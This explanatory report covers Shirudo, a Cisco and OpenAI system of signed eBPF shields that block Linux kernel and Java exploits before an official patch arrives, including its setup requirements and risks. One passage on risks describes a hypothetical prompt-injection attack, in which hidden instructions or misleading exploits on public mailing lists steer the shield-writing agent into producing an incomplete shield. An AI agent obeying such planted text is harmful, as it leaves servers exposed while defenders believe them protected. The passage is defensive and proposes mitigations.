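A network filter requires no change to the machine it protects. Unlike Shirudo, it can therefore protect Windows servers, appliances whose owners can't install software, and Linux machines that don't meet Shirudo's requirements. A company may have hundreds of such machines behind one filter.

A virtual patch is also easier to switch off than a Shirudo shield. If a new WAF rule breaks a shop's checkout page, an administrator can restore the page by disabling the rule in one place. After the operator withdraws a Shirudo shield, it stays active on each server until that server next checks the tree manifest. A server that has lost its connection to the registry keeps the shield, which may go on blocking legitimate work, until somebody repairs the connection.

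OWASP suggests approving virtual patches as quickly as antivirus updates, with less testing than a normal patch, because they don't modify the application's source code. Shields don't modify it either, but quick approval and lighter testing are harder to justify for them because they run in the kernel or inside the application, where a wrong decision can do more damage.

Leaving a shield in place after the vulnerability is fixed can be riskier than leaving a virtual patch. OWASP's guide mentions that many owners keep virtual patches after fixing the code because they like the extra logging. An old WAF rule for one web page does little harm, but an old shield that blocks a whole kernel feature could cause a puzzling failure a year later, when a new program needs that feature. Live Protect deals with this by retiring its shields, while Shirudo's operators have to remember to withdraw theirs.

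A WAF vendor can also write one rule and send it to all its customers, as vendors did for Log4Shell, whereas a company using Shirudo has to make its own shields for now. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that Cisco and OpenAI hope to eventually offer tested shields alongside public vulnerability disclosures. Each company would still have to try them on its own systems.

A company can use virtual patching and Shirudo together until it installs the official patch. Against a flaw like Log4Shell, it could turn on a WAF rule within hours for everything behind the firewall, then add shields on its most important servers to catch requests that get past the rule.

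| | Official patch | Live patch | Network virtual patch | Shirudo shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies it | The software's developers, usually through a distribution | Usually the distribution or a live patching vendor | A firewall vendor or the owner's security team | The owner's security team, with an AI agent |
| What must exist first | A finished fix | A finished fix and a build for the exact kernel | A filter in the path of the traffic, and a way to recognize the attack | Shirudo on the machine, a suitable place to intervene, and knowledge of how the attack works |
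| Restart needed | Yes, of the program or the whole machine | No | No | Not for eBPF shields on a prepared machine; possibly for Java |
| Removes the bug | Yes | Yes, in the running kernel | No | Usually not |
| What it covers | Any software that still receives fixes | Mainly serious kernel flaws | Attacks that cross the network in a form the filter can read | Kernel flaws with a suitable hook, and some flaws in Java applications |
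| How it typically fails | The owner installs it too late | The vendor has no version for that kernel or that flaw | A reworded attack gets through, or the filter rejects a valid request | No suitable hook exists, or the shield also blocks legitimate work |

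## What does it take to run Shirudo today?

Shirudo can load an eBPF shield without a restart only on a machine that its owner has prepared, which for now means booting it with a Linux kernel that contains the project's patches. Zorz lists this kernel and a TPM 2.0 chip as the requirements for production use.

### The kernel and the signing key

Drawing on the project's GitHub repository, Frontier's *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo to Govern the Patch Gap at Runtime* (2026) reports that the patched kernel must support Shirudo's signed-loader interface, the format software uses to pass a signed loader to the kernel. Frontier concludes that most companies can't install Shirudo like an ordinary program because they must first test a modified kernel and check that their hardware works with it.

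The kernel must also have BPF LSM compiled in and switched on at boot. The BPF keyring, which holds the operator's public key, exists only in kernels built with support for key storage. A company that wants to sign with ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant method, must turn on both ML-DSA and the hash function SHA-512 when building the kernel, because the ML-DSA option doesn't include SHA-512. It also needs OpenSSL 3.5 or later to create the key. These details come from the patch that adds the keyring, reproduced in *AI Trajectory* (2026), a record of how syzbot, an automated kernel tester, examined the patch on 28 August.

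### Set-up at boot

By default, the BPF keyring is empty and sealed. To use it, the owner has to change the initrd, a small temporary file system whose scripts run before the main system starts. The patch describes these steps:

1. The owner adds `bpf.keyring_unsealed=1` to the kernel's boot options, which leaves the keyring open.
2. A script in the initrd adds one or more public keys.
3. The script seals the keyring. Until then, the kernel ignores any keys in it.
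4. As an option, the script removes root's permission to change the keyring.

If a faulty script stops after step 2, the server runs normally but can't load shields signed with the operator's key. An administrator could seal the keyring by hand later, but an attacker with root could add their own key and seal it first. Rebooting with a corrected script is safer. A company could catch such mistakes before it needs an urgent shield by loading a harmless test upatch after every reboot.

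Without step 4, an attacker with root can't add a key to the sealed keyring but can delete the operator's, which blocks new shields until the next reboot. With it, administrators can't delete a key either, so if someone steals the operator's private key, the company has to reboot its servers to make them stop trusting that key. A security policy can't single out the stolen key, because the kernel doesn't pass the policy any information about which key in the BPF keyring verified a signature.

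Adding a replacement key also requires a reboot. The keyring can hold several keys, so a company could add a spare from the start and store its private key offline.

### Which kernel changes have reached Linux?

The patches matter less once their contents are in mainline, the official version of Linux that distributions build their kernels from. Part of this work, the first version of signature checking for eBPF programs, went into Linux 6.18, as Alden reported. The Linux kernel documentation of 10 September 2026 describes the reworked version, in which one signature covers both the loader and its data, but doesn't give a release number.

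The position of the other changes is less clear. In October, Fastabend and colleagues listed several as "recent kernel additions" and others as next steps, also without release numbers:

| Kernel change | Status |
|---|---|
| First version of signature checks | In Linux since 6.18 |
| One signature for the loader and its data | In the kernel documentation by 10 September 2026 |
| BPF keyring | Under review on 28 August, listed as a recent addition in October |
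| Labels that protect links and newly created files | Listed as recent additions in October |
| Network connections from inside the kernel, for status reports and alerts | Listed as a recent addition in October |
| Further labels, for example on control groups | Planned |
| Signatures that also cover attaching and removing a shield | Planned |
| Signed loading for every type of eBPF program | Planned |
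| More functions that a shield may skip | Planned |

The September documentation doesn't mention the BPF keyring, so it was probably not in mainline then. A "recent addition" may also be a change that the BPF developers have accepted into their own code but that hasn't reached a Linux release. On 24 November, Zorz and Frontier both reported that users still needed the patches. Some of the changes may not have been released by then, or the project may be using patches to add them to older kernels.

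Most servers won't get the changes as soon as mainline does. Enterprise distributions keep the same base kernel for years and add selected patches, so their customers may have to wait until the distributor adopts Shirudo's changes. A company that doesn't want to wait must build its own kernel. It then has to merge each security fix itself and usually can't use its distributor's live patches. A team that already builds its own kernels can do this fairly easily, but for others the extra work could lengthen the patch gap that Shirudo is meant to cover.

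Until mainline has everything Shirudo needs, its users have to run kernels that differ from the official stable ones. Distributions also deviate from the stable kernels, which Fastabend and colleagues call "broken".

### Preparing before the emergency

Suppose the invented company with two thousand servers adopts Shirudo. It tests the patched kernel, then reboots the servers into it over three weeks. If a dangerous flaw becomes public after the first week, the company can shield about 670 servers immediately. The other 1,330 need a reboot first, and if a kernel that fixes the flaw is available by then, the company could boot them into that instead and wouldn't need the shield. Preparing therefore helps mostly with flaws that become public after the rollout.

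One reboot can cover all the preparation, including the new kernel, BPF LSM, the keyring and any startup option for Java shields. Before rebooting, the company should list the other eBPF software on its servers, because Shirudo would block any unsigned programs that software loads after startup.

Shirudo may be hardest to set up on the machines that are hardest to patch. Borkmann and Fastabend list data-centre fleets, embedded devices and air-gapped devices (ones with no connection to outside networks) among the systems with long patch-and-reboot cycles. The owner of an embedded device often can't change its kernel, so the manufacturer would have to build Shirudo in. An air-gapped machine would need a registry inside its isolated network, and somebody would have to carry each new shield there.

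An owner who can't run the patched kernel but has BPF LSM could still write an eBPF shield and load it with ordinary tools, as Cloudflare did against CopyFail. BPF LSM is the only requirement. The shield can block the same attack, but it lacks Shirudo's signed delivery, its protection against an attacker with root and its record in the TPM. If the flaw itself gives attackers root, a shield that blocks the first attempt may be enough. Shirudo's extra protection matters if an attacker gets root some other way and then tries to remove the shield.

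### What people can try now

oaoage reports that the project offers a quick-start guide for a virtual machine, which lets people try Shirudo without changing a real server. Isovalent also runs a self-guided online lab. Bisi, who tried it, found it a good way to learn the workflow without building a test environment. The lab shows how the parts fit together but can't show how a shield would affect a company's own applications.

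Teams can also test shields in staging mode, where the software that loads a shield also supplies the public key, for example in a session keyring, so nobody has to add the key at boot. A team can run signed shields on a suitable kernel immediately and move the key to the BPF keyring at the next reboot. According to the patch's documentation, a signature checked this way proves little, because the same software chooses both the program and the key.

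Staging mode doesn't work on a machine that booted with the keyring's boot option, even if the set-up failed. A team that wants to try an experimental shield on a production server must therefore sign it with a key the server already trusts or use a separate test machine.

OpenAI has announced a technical webinar for 15 December. Isovalent says its engineers and OpenAI's will discuss Shirudo's background, concepts and future.

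### Licence and release status

Most of Shirudo's code is under the BSD 2-Clause licence, but its eBPF programs are available under both BSD terms and the GPL (GNU General Public License), the Linux kernel's licence. They include the GPL option because the kernel reserves many functions for eBPF programs that declare a GPL-compatible licence, and requires one for every BPF LSM program. A company that writes its own shields for LSM hooks must also declare a compatible licence.

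According to Frontier, the GitHub repository labels Shirudo as pre-release software. Neither company appears to have announced a newer release by early December.

### The Secure Infrastructure Project

According to Wheatley, Shirudo is the first part of the Secure Infrastructure Project, which aims for systems that are hardened by default, immutable and easy to rebuild from an earlier good state. The owner of an immutable system updates it by replacing the whole system image instead of changing the installed software in place, and can return to the previous image if something goes wrong. Wheatley adds that the systems would rely on TPMs and use reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and reward, to test their own defences. The article doesn't explain how this would work.

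If companies could rebuild machines quickly and safely, they could also install patches sooner and would need fewer shields. This fits the priorities of Shirudo's developers, Fastabend and colleagues, who put "massive hardening" first, to reduce the amount of code that attackers can reach. Their second priority is fast mitigations, which are Shirudo's main purpose.

The project's name may not be settled. Wheatley calls it the "Secure Infrastructure Project", but Cisco's press release calls Shirudo itself the new project in the headline and refers only to "an open source effort" in the summary. Frontier points out that Shirudo protects Linux servers and doesn't control an AI agent's behaviour, instructions or permissions. Cisco also promises in the headline to "safeguard agentic AI", but Shirudo would protect a server that runs AI agents in the same way as one that runs a database.

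Cisco and OpenAI launched Shirudo together, and no other company is known to have joined as a partner. OpenAI invites developers, security researchers and infrastructure operators to contribute, but neither company appears to have said who makes the final decision on proposed changes or whether an independent foundation will take over the project. Isovalent has some experience of such a transfer, because its networking software Cilium joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in 2021.

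### Shared shields

MoveTheNeedle.news reports that the partners plan to publish tested shields alongside vulnerability disclosures. Governance would matter more if they did. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expresses a similar aim in the company's announcement, as quoted by Zorz, saying that when one team finds a better protection, others "don't have to start from scratch".

This would help smaller companies most, because they may have nobody who can judge an AI-written kernel program. It would also avoid duplicate work. If a thousand companies each took four hours to write and test a shield for the same flaw, that would be 4,000 hours of work. With a shared shield, each might need only an hour to test it on its own systems.

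A company could use a shared shield in two ways. It could review the code and sign it with its own key, which takes time but leaves the decision to the company. Or it could add the publisher's key to its keyring and let the shield load directly. That would be faster, but the kernel would then accept any eBPF program the publisher signed, not just shields, as long as it passed the verifier. The company could still decide which packages its servers fetch. Smaller companies would probably prefer the second way, so it matters who controls the publisher's key.

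Frontier lists what buyers should know about any temporary protection, including who generated and approved it, what it blocks, when it expires and how to remove it. A shared shield would also need a list of the kernel builds it was tested on. The partners haven't given a date for the service or said who would test the shields.

### Known use

No public reports describe anyone running Shirudo in production. Cisco's Live Protect is in commercial use, but it relies on Tetragon, Shirudo's predecessor.

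All the reported uses are trials by Shirudo's makers. Besides the trial on 489 vulnerabilities and the Java4Shell test, Cisco reported blocking attempts to exploit a flaw in PHP, a language for web applications, according to Frontier. The shield was probably an eBPF one, because a Java agent can't change a PHP program. If so, this test would be better evidence for the main part of Shirudo than the Java4Shell test, but Frontier doesn't identify the flaw or describe the test.

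Bisi, writing four days after the launch, planned to study Shirudo with colleagues before the end of the year.

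## What could go wrong?

Shirudo has no known production users yet, so most evidence about its risks comes from similar software. The most relevant accident happened on Windows.

### One bad shield on every server

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Part of CrowdStrike's software ran inside the Windows kernel and checked activity against rules the company sent out as data. The new rules used 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the twenty-first, it read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing on startup, so administrators had to repair them by hand.

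eBPF would probably have prevented that crash. The verifier rejects a program that might read past the end of its data, so the programmers would have had to add a check before the code could run at all.

But eBPF programs can still crash a machine if the kernel code around them has a bug. In June 2024, a month before the Windows outage, Red Hat warned that CrowdStrike's Linux software was crashing machines running one kernel version. The software was using eBPF, and the fault was apparently in the kernel. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline* (2026), a digest of changes to the kernel, describes a similar bug that developers fixed in September 2026. At two hooks that report signals between processes, Linux sometimes passed an eBPF program the number 0 or 1 instead of a memory address. A program that tried to read from that address crashed the kernel, so even a detector with no malicious code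 could have passed the verifier and then caused a crash.

eBPF also does nothing about a shield that refuses the wrong operation. All the servers would stay up, but they might stop doing their work. Shirudo could spread such a mistake quickly. If servers check the registry every ten minutes, the whole fleet has the bad shield within ten minutes.

A faulty shield may be hard to withdraw. Suppose a shield against a network flaw mistakenly blocks all outgoing connections. The operator can publish an entry that deletes the shield, but the servers can no longer reach the registry to fetch it. A local administrator can't simply delete the shield, because Shirudo's labels protect it even from root. Rebooting might not help either, since Shirudo applies its upatches during start-up, according to Fastabend and colleagues. Somebody might then have to start each server without Shirudo, which would resemble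 the CrowdStrike repairs. A timer that removed any new shield after the server lost contact with the registry would prevent this.

The usual safeguard is a staged rollout. CrowdStrike sent its rules to all customers at once, and afterwards promised to release them in stages. Shirudo's selectors should allow staged rollouts too. The hypothetical company with two thousand servers could load a shield on 20 of them, on 200 an hour later and on the rest an hour after that. A shield that breaks something immediately would affect 1% of the fleet, but most servers would stay exposed for two more hours.

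In the developers' own trial, mitigations often had side effects. According to KBY Technologies, Cisco says a shield starts blocking only when the evidence shows that blocking is safe. Someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Flaws in eBPF itself

An attacker can use eBPF against the machine it is supposed to protect. If the verifier wrongly accepts a malicious program, that program can corrupt kernel memory. *SoK*, a review of eBPF's memory safety by Huang, Sampson and colleagues, explains that nothing checks the program's memory accesses while it is running. The kernel functions that eBPF programs call mostly rely on the verifier too.

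The verifier has become harder to get right as it has grown. Huang and colleagues found that by Linux 6.11 it had 11 times as much code as the first version. In 2023, developers added 595 lines to support one type of loop. The automated tester syzbot had reported 325 memory-error bugs in eBPF since 2016, more than half of them since 2023, and 45 were still open when the researchers counted. Better testing may explain part of the increase in reports.

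A 2023 flaw, CVE-2023-2163, shows how the verifier can fail. To save time, the verifier skips a path through a program if it has already checked an equivalent one. To compare paths, it must track which values depend on each other. Because of the flaw, it didn't record that an address depended on an offset the program had added to it. It could therefore skip a path on which a program reserved 64 bytes of memory and then used an address 128 bytes from the start. Attackers could use this to write anywhere in kernel memory.

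Two reviews from 2024 were more reassuring. Brown (2024) announced both in *Threat Model and Independent Verifier Audit Examine the Security of eBPF*, written for the eBPF Foundation, which paid for the reviews. The security firm ControlPlane wrote a threat model and found eBPF highly secure in general. It recommended giving each program only the permissions it needs, protecting the tools that build programs, and disabling eBPF by default for users without special rights. Another security firm, NCC Group, audited the verifier's code. The most serious flaw it found let an attacker with high privileges read and write any kernel memory, and the developers have fixed it. The auditors also advised splitting up complex functions and better documenting what the verifier enforces.

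A separate audit by STAR Labs produced 14 findings, eight of them high-risk, including ways to bypass the verifier. Mulligan, in *Strengthening eBPF Security*, reports that the auditors found no independent vulnerabilities in the compilers that turn eBPF bytecode into processor instructions, so the verifier seems to be the weaker part. When Mulligan wrote, developers had fixed two of the low-risk findings and were still handling the other 12. They were also extending a Linux tool that detects bad memory accesses to cover running eBPF programs, but the extension is still in development and so far is meant for finding bugs, not protecting production servers.

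Mulligan works for Isovalent and sits on the eBPF Foundation's board, which Isovalent's Thomas Graf chaired in 2024. Shirudo's makers therefore have an interest in how these audits turn out. But outside firms did the audits and reported serious flaws, so the results are still useful evidence.

Kernel Dispatch lists 26 code changes from September 2026 that fixed more ways to get past the verifier. Before one of the fixes, a program could compare two pointers and make the verifier stop treating one of them as possibly empty. The program could then get around the rule that it must test a pointer before using it. According to Kernel Dispatch, even programs from users without special rights could have exploited some of the flaws, which supports ControlPlane's advice to keep those users out.

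Shirudo makes most of these flaws harder to exploit. An attacker normally has to load a malicious eBPF program first, and Shirudo blocks unsigned programs after start-up, even from root. In this respect, a server with Shirudo may be safer than an ordinary Linux server.

The remaining danger is mostly accidental. Huang and colleagues could not fully prove the safety of 1.6% to 3.7% of the memory operations in the public eBPF programs they examined, so programs written without malicious intent rarely rely on the verifier's weak points. AI-written shields might do so more often, because an agent revises a rejected program until the verifier accepts it. These revisions usually fix a real problem, but occasionally the agent could produce an unsafe program that the verifier accepts by mistake.

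Attackers could also target Shirudo's own software, which downloads packages over the network and has permission to remove shields. OpenNET's *Cisco и OpenAI развивают Shirudo, BPF-платформу для блокирования уязвимостей до их исправления* (2026) reports that the software is written in C, which doesn't automatically check memory accesses. A malformed package that exploited a bug in that code could give an attacker the same permissions.

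### An attacker inside the kernel

An attacker who can write to kernel memory can bypass Shirudo's protection or switch it off. OpenNET writes that even root access isn't enough to do so. That is the design goal, and it may hold for a root user who has to go through the kernel for everything.

All kernel code shares one memory. An attacker who can write anywhere in it could stop a shield from running by changing the instruction that calls it. They could also add their own program to the shield's list of exceptions, or alter the kernel's record of whether a signature was valid. Linux marks some of this memory as read-only, but the kernel controls those marks, so an attacker with enough control of the kernel can remove them.

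Fastabend and colleagues accept this limit. They want eBPF security to count as part of the trusted computing base, the set of components that must all work correctly for a machine to be secure. The kernel is also in that set, so a flaw in either can defeat Shirudo.

The practical risk depends on how many other kernel flaws an attacker can use. KBY Technologies describes an OpenAI research project from October 2026 in which an AI system reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, then produced 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user higher privileges on a common Linux distribution. The run cost about $1.2 million in model use, or less than $1,300 per exploit. OpenAI reported the findings along with patches, but a company that had shielded every publicly known flaw would still have been exposed to the unannounced ones.

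A shield for one kernel flaw is still useful, because many attackers have only the exploit currently circulating. Protection against better-equipped attackers has to come partly from outside the kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can stop a guest's kernel from changing its own code. Monitoring on another machine can raise an alarm when a server's status reports stop, though an attacker who controls the kernel may be able to fake the reports.

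### Stolen keys and careless approvals

A server accepts any shield with a valid signature, so an attacker may attack the signing process instead of the server. The most direct way is to steal the operator's private key. A company can store the key in a hardware device that signs files but never releases it.

An attacker might not need the signing key if they can get the build system to sign malicious code. Marking a new version in the code repository triggers a build, so taking over the right developer's account might be enough. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders added malicious code while the company was building its network management software. SolarWinds signed the result, and about 18,000 customers received it.

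An attacker can sometimes make short-lived permission to sign permanent. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore, a widely used system for signing software, that let an attacker do this with a single stolen login token. Nothing suggests that this flaw affects Shirudo, but a company that connects its signing to such a service also relies on that service's security.

The kernel can limit the damage somewhat. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a security policy can apply different rules to different types of eBPF program. The sample policy there permits anything a signed loader installs. A stricter policy could refuse any of those programs whose type the company's shields don't use. An attacker with the key would have fewer options but could still do a lot of harm with the permitted types. Requiring a second person to approve each new version would be a simpler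 protection.

The people who approve a shield also have to catch honest mistakes, and there is evidence that AI-written code wears reviewers out. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes a reviewer who gave up the role because "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much". Kernel reviewers are experts and can decline patches, whereas a security team that receives a shield during an attack knows less about the kernel and has a strong reason to approve it.

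An outsider might also influence what the agent writes, because agents in Shirudo's workflow read public mailing lists and vulnerability reports. An attacker could post a misleading exploit that uses only one of two ways to trigger a flaw, or hide instructions to the agent in a message. The shield might then block the published exploit but leave the other way open. No such attack on Shirudo has been publicly reported, but AI agents are known to be vulnerable to hidden instructions. A team can reduce the risk by testing each shield against an exploit from an independent source and by running the agent that writes shields on a machine without access to the signing system.

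### What a shield reveals

Attackers have long compared old and new versions of a program to find the flaw a patch fixes. In 2008, researchers led by David Brumley automated this for five Microsoft programs and produced each exploit within minutes. AI agents can now try the same with kernel patches.

A shield may be even easier to study than a software update. An update can contain hundreds of changes, and its authors may not say which of them matter for security, while a shield has one purpose. Its hook shows roughly where the flaw is, and its condition shows which input is dangerous. If a shield refuses messages longer than 256 bytes, an attacker knows to try one of 257. Distributing only the compiled program doesn't hide this, because the package has to record which kernel data the shield reads so that it can work on different kernel versions. If the package also includes the reproducer,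 an attacker gets the first half of an exploit.

Once the official patch is out, a shield reveals little that attackers couldn't learn anyway. OpenNET reports that the project's public repository already has shields for several kernel vulnerabilities.

Publishing a shield before the patch protects the machines that run Shirudo but makes all the others easier to attack, because the shield reveals the flaw. If one Linux server in a hundred ran Shirudo, publication would protect that one and show attackers how to reach the other 99. This could still be worthwhile if attackers were already using the flaw widely, since they would learn little from the shield.

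A company can keep an early shield in its own registry and leave out the reproducer. It can also choose a broad shield, which reveals less about the flaw. In the CopyFail example, blocking all AF_ALG sockets shows which feature has a problem but not where the faulty write is. The partners plan to publish shared shields alongside vulnerability disclosures, which avoids revealing a secret flaw. But this means other companies get no protection from a shared shield until the flaw is disclosed, even if a working shield already exists.

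### Missed variants and postponed patches

Software vendors often fail to block every form of an attack, even though they know their own code. In the first half of 2022, Google's Project Zero team counted 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before a fix was available. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. *Microsoft Defender Falls Into a Patch-and-Bypass Cycle* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a recent case in which a researcher reported a way around Microsoft's latest fix for its Defender antivirus software, after earlier rounds of fixes and bypasses. Shield writers usually have less time than the vendor and know the code less well, so shields will probably miss variants at least as often.

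Companies may take longer to patch machines that Shirudo shields. A team with forty urgent jobs could reasonably leave those machines until last. A shield that misses some attacks is still better than none if the company patches just as soon, but a delay could cancel out the benefit.

A simple calculation shows when the delay cancels out the benefit. If attacks arrive at a steady rate, the risk is proportional to the time until the patch multiplied by the share of attacks that get through:

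| Share of attacks the shield stops | Time until the patch | Equivalent time without protection |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 90% | 3 weeks | 0.3 weeks |
| 90% | 26 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| 90% | 52 weeks | 5.2 weeks |
| 50% | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |

A company using a shield that stops 90% of attacks is worse off only if it takes more than ten times as long to patch as it would without the shield, or more than twice as long if the shield stops half. The real limits are probably lower, because attackers who fail will look for variants, and the shield gets weaker as they find them.

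Little data seems to exist on how long companies use temporary protections instead of a patch. Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the Log4j software library, gives some indication. In 2022, the US Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer, although filters and fixes had both been available within days. But this forecast doesn't separate owners who relied on a filter from those who did nothing.

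According to KBY Technologies, Cisco's workflow removes each shield when the real patch arrives. This prevents forgotten shields but doesn't make anyone install the patch. A fixed expiry date would put more pressure on the team to patch, but it could also leave a vulnerable machine unprotected. Sending reminders to a named person and keeping the flaw marked as open in the company's records seems safer.

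Some machines will never get a patch. OpenNET suggests using Shirudo on devices whose makers have stopped releasing updates. A permanent shield would be better than no protection on these devices, as long as the owner can run Shirudo's kernel and doesn't treat one shield as a reason to keep an old device connected for years.

### Published criticism and the project's answers

Most published criticism of Shirudo is about how early the project is. KBY Technologies calls it a "useful idea, wrong thing to rush" and advises most teams not to switch it on yet. Kovacs is similarly cautious. LeMagIT is more sceptical about how many attacks Shirudo can stop, and the developers' small number of verified mitigations partly supports that view.

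Bisi worries more about control than coverage, and considers the signing and the TPM record the most important parts of the design because they let a company react quickly without accepting unknown code. They address the concern that a stranger could load a shield, but they don't help if the company itself approves a bad one.

KBY Technologies points out that OpenAI's role is awkward. AI models like OpenAI's find flaws faster, which lengthens the list of patches that companies have to install, and OpenAI now offers a way to cope with that list. Cisco says that the start-up Calif used an OpenAI model to find both Java4Shell and the PHP flaw that Shirudo's makers have used in tests. OpenAI presents finding flaws and shielding against them as parts of the same effort to help defenders. Other companies' models can find such flaws too, so withholding OpenAI's would probably not remove the need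 for faster protection.

Kernel developers have mostly criticized the ideas behind Shirudo rather than the project itself. Kroah-Hartman's call for more frequent updates and Hocko's case for live patches both came before the launch. Hocko's objection to switching off functions only partly applies to Shirudo, because its shields can refuse an operation only where the kernel allows it. But the crash Mei reported shows that even refusing an operation there isn't always safe.
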